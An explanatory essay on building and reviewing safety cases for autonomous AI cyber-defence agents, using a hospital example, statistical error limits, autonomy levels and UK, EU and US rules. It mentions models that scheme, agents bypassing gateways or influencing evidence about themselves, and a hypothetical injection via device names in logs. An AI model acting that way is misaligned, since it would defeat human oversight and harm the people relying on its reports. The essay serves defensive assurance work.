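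The best-known failure of this kind is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. He called their work "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls the wider danger a paperwork culture, in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

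Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and probably the most prominent critic of safety cases, makes a similar complaint. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias), and anyone writing a safety case starts with a claim to support. She wants certifiers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

Supporters of safety cases accept much of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases at the University of York, reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the belief that safety cases are only ever written at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce.

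The bias could enter the hospital's case through a single estimate. Suppose that in 120 days of shadow running the agent decided once to block the outside laboratory's address, and the investigators have to estimate how long results would have stopped arriving. An interruption of ten minutes or more counts as serious. An estimate of nine minutes would leave the trial with no serious wrong actions, while an estimate of eleven would give it one and raise the upper limit on such actions from nine a year to about 14. An author who needs a clean trial will be inclined to favour the lower estimate.

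One way to counter positive bias in a safety case is to argue for both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of the system, as *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), proposes. The club thinks that Leveson's approach, used alone, could replace a positive bias with a negative one. It also holds that a well-made case that fails to support its main claim has still succeeded, because people learn from it that the system is not ready.

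The hospital group can do this by keeping a permanent list of defeaters. Each entry would state why the claim might fail, what evidence would settle it and who decides. Nobody could delete an entry, only mark it resolved and say why. The entry "Analysts approve proposals unread during a surge" would stay open until the group had run its exercises with forty proposals in an hour.

Independent reviewers can then look for defeaters the authors missed, and the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defeaters, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12. If she also found half of all the defeaters, there are about 20, of which the two reviewers found 16 and missed about 4. The estimate is too low if both reviewers notice the same obvious problems, so the group should choose people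 with different backgrounds, such as a nurse manager and a penetration tester.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports several difficulties with independent review, drawn from discussions about using assurance cases to certify autonomous machines. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case, but it is hard to find objective criteria that would make them do so. Auditors also need extensive expertise in both safety and data science, and a supplier may want to hide the inner part of its argument to protect its intellectual property. The hospital's reviewer should treat anything the supplier will not show her as an assumption.

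### A case that argued for more work

A safety case can also change the decision it was meant to support. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a trial safety case for an AI agent that writes software. In the trial, the chief executive of RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with people, wants to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' code. A team of four played the safety experts and the decision-maker over 12 weeks.

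They first tried to rely on an existing safety case from Google DeepMind, which argued that the model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims of its own. The case did not transfer, because its claim covered use inside Google and assumed Google's oversight, which customers do not get with the model. Reviewers had also taken its threshold for severe harm to be more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted losses below $10 million, and the case had unresolved defeaters.

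The team narrowed the plan to product development and added controls, including physical limits on the robots that no code can override and checks on all the agent's code before it enters the product. Its main claim was that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. No trial could establish this directly, because by the 3/n rule it would take 30,000 three-month periods without such harm, or 7,500 years. The claim therefore has to rest on the controls.

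The team had no evidence yet that the new controls worked, so it changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for building and testing the controls. The finished argument is that the team could make a case for deployment if the tests succeed.

Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters and rate how serious each is. One is that the agent may act faster than its overseers can respond. Another is that nobody derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. A third, which they think no further evidence could resolve, is that employees may change their behaviour unpredictably as they keep using the agent.

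A reviewer could add a nineteenth. The team divides its 1 in 10,000 between harms involving human malice (1 in 20,000), mistakes by the agent (1 in 40,000) and scheming (1 in 40,000), which adds up correctly. It then divides scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm through the company's other systems, but allows the full 1 in 40,000 for the code, which leaves nothing for the other systems. The draft says this last division is unfinished, but the error shows that an outsider can find problems by checking the arithmetic.

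Changing the decision to "fund more work" does not remove the bias either, because a project team would like to reach that conclusion. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the cost of the work with the benefit of using the agent. A hospital board in the same position should set a budget and a date, and decide beforehand which results would end the project.

Barrett and colleagues also ask whether the person who signs understands the case. That person would state in writing what she does not understand and whether her decision depends on it. The chair of the hospital's board should be able to say what would happen if the analysts' catch rate fell from eight in nine to one in two, because her decision depends on it, but she need not be able to derive the 3/n rule. Barrett and colleagues wrote tests of this kind but did not try them on anyone.

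### Promoting one action at a time

The board can decide on each action separately instead of accepting or rejecting the whole agent. The Levels that the group proposed for the six actions are the ones it hopes to reach eventually. The group can start every response action at Level 1 or 2 and promote each one separately. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advised that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature.

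Suppose the agent has worked at Level 2 for several months, and the group is considering Level 3 for two actions. The table lists the evidence.

| Question for the reviewer | Isolating an office computer | Isolating a clinical server |
|---|---|---|
| What does one wrong isolation do? | Usually stops one person's work | Takes records or scans away from a whole site |
| Does anything secretly depend on the machine? | Staff have disconnected every office computer in turn to find out | An essential service openly depends on it |
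| Can an analyst undo it in time? | Yes, in at least eight of nine tests with false notices | She can reconnect it in minutes, but staff need hours to catch up |
| How sure must the agent be of an attack? | More than 1% | More than 40% |
| Do the limits contain a run of errors? | Yes, at five computers an hour | No, because one server is already too many |
| Decision | Level 3 | Stay at Level 2 |

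For the second row, testing a sample of office computers is not enough. Suppose the agent isolates two healthy office computers a day, or 730 a year, which is plausible when most alerts are false. If staff disconnect a random sample of 300 and no essential service stops, then under the 3/n rule, up to 1% of the rest could still be essential. The agent could therefore take about seven serious wrong actions a year (1% of 730), before anyone reverses them. To prevent this, the group has to test every office computer, which is possible because there are only a few thousand, and put the essential ones on the protected list.

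The fourth row is the reason the agent's autonomy over clinical servers can't yet be raised. The agent makes about two decisions a day that concern these servers, or about 240 in 120 days of shadow running. Suppose that in 12 of them it put the chance of an attack at about 70%, and investigators found 8 real attacks. That is 67%, close to the agent's estimate. But with only 12 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 90%, and at 35% the agent should have waited for an analyst. The group needs several times as many cases, but real attacks on servers are rare.

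Error rates alone would not have distinguished the two actions. If the agent makes no serious error with either during the same 120 days, the upper limit for each is nine serious errors a year, however often the agent takes that action. The group should also not add these limits together. Adding the limits for five response actions would give 45 a year, although the same trial supports a limit of nine for all five combined.

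Moving office computers to Level 4 would need different evidence, because the third row would no longer apply. Nobody would undo a wrong isolation, so the group would have to rely on the agent's error rate, the gateway's overnight limit of twenty computers and the monitor that restores services automatically.

The agent must have no part in any decision to raise its autonomy level. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from every country in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance co-wrote, states that designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval. It also calls for mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving to riskier ones by itself.

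### Moving an action back down

The same guidance recommends continuous evaluation to decide when to reduce an agent's autonomy and access. The group should write the rules for these reductions before it first raises an agent's autonomy level, because nobody will have a success to defend yet.

One serious wrong action does not disprove a claimed rate of one a year. An agent that exactly meets that target has about an 8% chance of taking one in any given month, but only about a 0.3% chance of taking two. The group could therefore investigate after one and reject the main claim after two in the same month.

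It need not wait for the second before acting, however. Returning an action to Level 2 adds little work. If 20 of the 60 daily decisions concern office computers, analysts would have 20 more approvals a day, which would take about three hours and twenty minutes. A sensible rule is to return an action to Level 2 after any serious error, until the investigation ends. Any attempt to bypass the gateway should return the whole agent to Level 1, because all the actions come from one program. The group should rehearse these changes, since analysts who have not approved an isolation for a year may be slow at it.

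Such rules are necessary because of a bias described in the club's guidance. After months or years of work on a case, authors may dismiss new evidence that contradicts it, such as a growing number of failures in service.

### What makes a case invalid

A safety case can also lapse when nothing has gone wrong. Barrett and colleagues tie their claim about code checks to a particular model version, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these changes, the updated agent may only propose code until it passes the tests again. The hospital's equivalent is to return every response action to Level 2 or below.

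Not all the evidence is lost each time. The table shows what the group would have to establish again after four kinds of change.

| Change | Evidence the group has to renew | Evidence that usually carries over |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Error rate, stated probabilities, resistance to attackers, conduct | Tests of backups, tests of office computers, most tests of the gateway |
| New tool or wider permissions | Tests of every limit the tool might get round, and of conduct | Catch rate for the old actions, if their approval screen is the same |
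| Changed network, such as a new wing | Inventory, protected list and shadow running for the new part | Results for the old part, if the new one does not alter how it works |
| New kind of attack | Tests against that attack, and the catch rate during it | Limits that hold whatever the agent decides |

The last column contains judgements that a reviewer should challenge. For example, the catch rate may not hold for a new model version. If the new version writes more persuasive explanations, analysts may approve more of its mistakes, even though neither the analysts nor the screen has changed. A stronger model may also bypass a gateway that its predecessor did not.

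Huang counts even a small edit to the agent's instructions as a new deployment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, applies a similar rule only to material changes. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions is probably not material, but people who want to avoid a new trial will be tempted to describe larger edits as immaterial too. The reviewer should therefore decide which changes are material, rather than the team that made them.

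A new kind of attack is the easiest change to miss, because nothing at the hospital has changed and no supplier sends a notice. Suppose researchers publish a way to hide instructions in wireless device names, which the agent reads in its logs. The evidence that attackers cannot misuse the agent is then out of date, even though the agent itself has not changed. Someone at the group needs to be responsible for reading such reports and have the authority to lower a Level the same day.

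### A model that changes every 60 days

Suppose the agent's supplier updates the model every 60 days. At 60 decisions a day, each version makes 3,600 decisions before the next one replaces it. If investigators find no serious wrong action among them, the 3/n rule puts the error rate below 3 in 3,600, or 1 in 1,200. With 21,900 decisions a year, that allows

21,900 / 1,200 ≈ 18 serious wrong actions a year.

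The group's target is one. Waiting longer does not help, because each update restarts the count.

At Level 2, the analysts would reduce the 18 to about two if they stopped eight in nine. They would have to stop about 95% to reduce it to one. At Level 4 nobody stops any, so the evidence falls short by a factor of 18.

Frequent updates also weaken the 95% confidence. A version that would cause 18 serious wrong actions a year has a 5% chance of completing its 60-day trial without one. The group would run six such trials a year, and if all six versions were that bad, the chance that at least one would pass is about 26%.

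The simplest remedy is to skip updates. The group could adopt every second version, run it in shadow for 120 days and then use it for 120 days while its successor runs in shadow. Each adopted version would then have made 7,200 decisions in shadow before it acted. This supports a limit of nine a year, which would fall to one if analysts stopped eight in nine. The supplier would have to keep each version available for 240 days, so the contract should require this. For Level 4, the trial alone takes three years. Few suppliers are likely to keep a model unchanged for that long, and by the end it would be defending against attackers with much newer models.

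The group could also replay old incidents. Suppose it has records of 7,200 decisions that investigators have already graded, with no serious wrong actions among them. A new version could work through them in about a day. If it makes the same choice in 98% of cases, investigators need to judge only the 144 that differ. If none of those is a serious wrong action, the new version has a clean record on 7,200 decisions instead of 3,600.

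That record is weaker than a live one for three reasons. The supplier may have used the same incidents to improve the new version. If the new version tries to open a log that the old one never opened, the recording won't contain it. Replay also tests the agent only against last year's attacks. Replay is a good way to reject a bad update quickly, and the group should do it every time, but 60 days of new incidents may reveal more about the agent than replaying 7,200 old ones.

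The supplier's record of past updates is also weak evidence that future ones will be safe. After three years, the group might have seen 18 updates, none of which introduced a serious fault. By the 3/n rule, that shows only that fewer than about one update in six introduces such a fault. With six updates a year, the group could still expect up to one faulty update every year.

### Keeping the case up to date

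These changes are so frequent that a case the group reviews once a year will be wrong for most of the year. The usual answer is to maintain the case while the system runs. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the American military, makes this the last of three phases, after preparing for assurance and establishing it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club likewise wants a case to respond to changes in design, use and knowledge throughout a system's life.

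Dykstra (2026) proposes in *Accountable partial understanding* that organisations track the assumptions behind systems such as autonomous cyber defence agents, which are one of the paper's three examples. One suggested measure is "invalidation latency", roughly the time between an assumption ceasing to hold and the organisation withdrawing what depended on it.

The hospital can measure this directly. Suppose the group updates its inventory every Sunday, and on Monday radiologists start reading scans on a computer that the inventory lists as an office machine. For six days, the agent is allowed to isolate that computer without approval, and it makes about 360 decisions using an outdated list. A daily update would cut that to about 60. The group can test the whole process by changing a spare machine's role without warning and timing how long the gateway takes to protect it.

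Software can do some of this work, such as linking the claim about the catch rate to the latest results from planted proposals and returning an action to Level 2 when the rate falls too low. But automatic updating can also produce a case that always looks healthy. Barrett and colleagues point out that an agent inside an organisation may influence the evidence about itself, and they give no weight to anything it writes unless another source confirms it. In the hospital, that would rule out counting incidents from the agent's own summaries. The safest arrangement is to let software lower a Level by itself but allow only people to raise one.

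### Who asks for a safety case

Outside a few industries, nobody requires a safety case for a defence agent, so nobody has to accept one. The closest thing to a common standard for such agents is the Five Eyes guidance, which CISA and its partners released on 1 May 2026. In it, the agencies do not ask for a safety case, but they do recommend STPA, a hazard analysis method developed by Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases.

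The guidance is also stricter than the hospital's plan. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should prevent them from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. Isolating a clinical server at Level 2 would satisfy the rule on approval but is hard to call low-risk. Even reading logs at Level 4 is doubtful if the logs contain patient data. The guidance is not legally binding, so the group may depart from it, but it should state in its safety case where and why. The agencies concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible".

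In England, the standard DCB0160 already requires health organisations to write a clinical safety case for health IT they deploy. It is arguable whether a security tool counts as health IT, but a patient records system does. If the agent can disconnect that system's server, the group would be wise to include the agent in the system's safety case.

British defence has the most developed rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to all defence projects that include AI. Several of its requirements match the steps of a safety case for a defence agent:

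- A project team must assess the system's impact on people for every level of autonomy at which it can operate.
- The team must assess the ethical risks at the outset and again when a material change alters the overall risk.
- It must show that performance targets are met with a confidence that matches the risk of failure. Where AI replaces people or older software, it must consider their performance targets too.
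- Operators must take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until somebody at the right level has reviewed it.

The risk rating determines who approves a project. Individual defence organisations can approve minor and moderate risks. Severe and major risks go to a body such as the ministry's investment committee, and critical ones to the ministry's second most senior official or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating depends on the risk that remains if the controls work as intended. A risky agent could therefore be accepted without senior approval, because a Level 4 agent behind a good gateway looks safe if reviewers assume the gateway works. A reviewer should ask for a second rating that assumes the most important control has failed.

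The ministry describes the document as an ideal end state in many respects, because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It also promised to review the document at least every two years, so the November 2024 version is now due for review.

The law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in Defence* reports that, under the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, teams should include risks specific to AI in their broader safety cases. The ministry's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026) links safety case reports, where they apply, to the points at which officials approve equipment. A defence agent on a warship would therefore probably appear in the ship's safety case. A later Burges Salmon article on the ministry's guidance for industry reports that assurance should be repeated rather than done once.

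The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warns that AI may bring risks that are hard to quantify in a system's safety case. It says it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve these risks without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the system so that other parts contain the AI's errors. For a defence agent, that means relying first on the gateway and only then on the agent's error rate.

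### Laws that leave defence agents out

Two prominent sets of rules on AI largely exclude this kind of system. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components.

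An electricity company's defence agent would therefore probably be exempt from those duties, even if it could cut off the computers that run the grid, because the exclusion depends on the agent's purpose rather than the damage it could do. That purpose must be the agent's only one ("solely"), so the exclusion might no longer apply if the company also used the agent to restart failed control equipment. The Act does not apply at all to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

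The American military's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, has a similar gap. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, summarises the directive's central principle as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the version reissued on 25 January 2023 does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. The directive therefore neither prohibits an American commander from running a defence agent at Level 4 nor provides a process for approving it. The commander has to look instead to the rules on cyber operations and on testing military equipment.

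### Effects in other countries

Neither text settles what happens when an agent affects a computer abroad. For the hospital, the important distinction is between its own equipment and other people's. If the agent blocks a foreign laboratory's address, it changes only the hospital's firewall. The hospital is generally free to refuse traffic, although doing so may break its contract with the laboratory.

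The hospital's board has no power at any Level to let the agent access the attacker's server to delete stolen records. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to access or impair somebody else's computer without authority, and it has no general exception for victims who strike back. The country where the server is located will have its own law, and the server may belong to an innocent company that the attacker has broken into. The safety case should therefore show that the gateway rejects every command aimed at a device the group does not own.

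Governments have more freedom but disagree about its limits. Britain has held since 2018 that international law contains no separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace, beyond the ban on intervening in its affairs. France holds that a cyber operation with effects on its territory can violate its sovereignty. Britain could therefore consider a British military agent's action on a server in France lawful while France considered it unlawful. At Level 4, a person would learn which country the agent had entered only at the next review, so lawyers would have to set its geographical limits before it runs.
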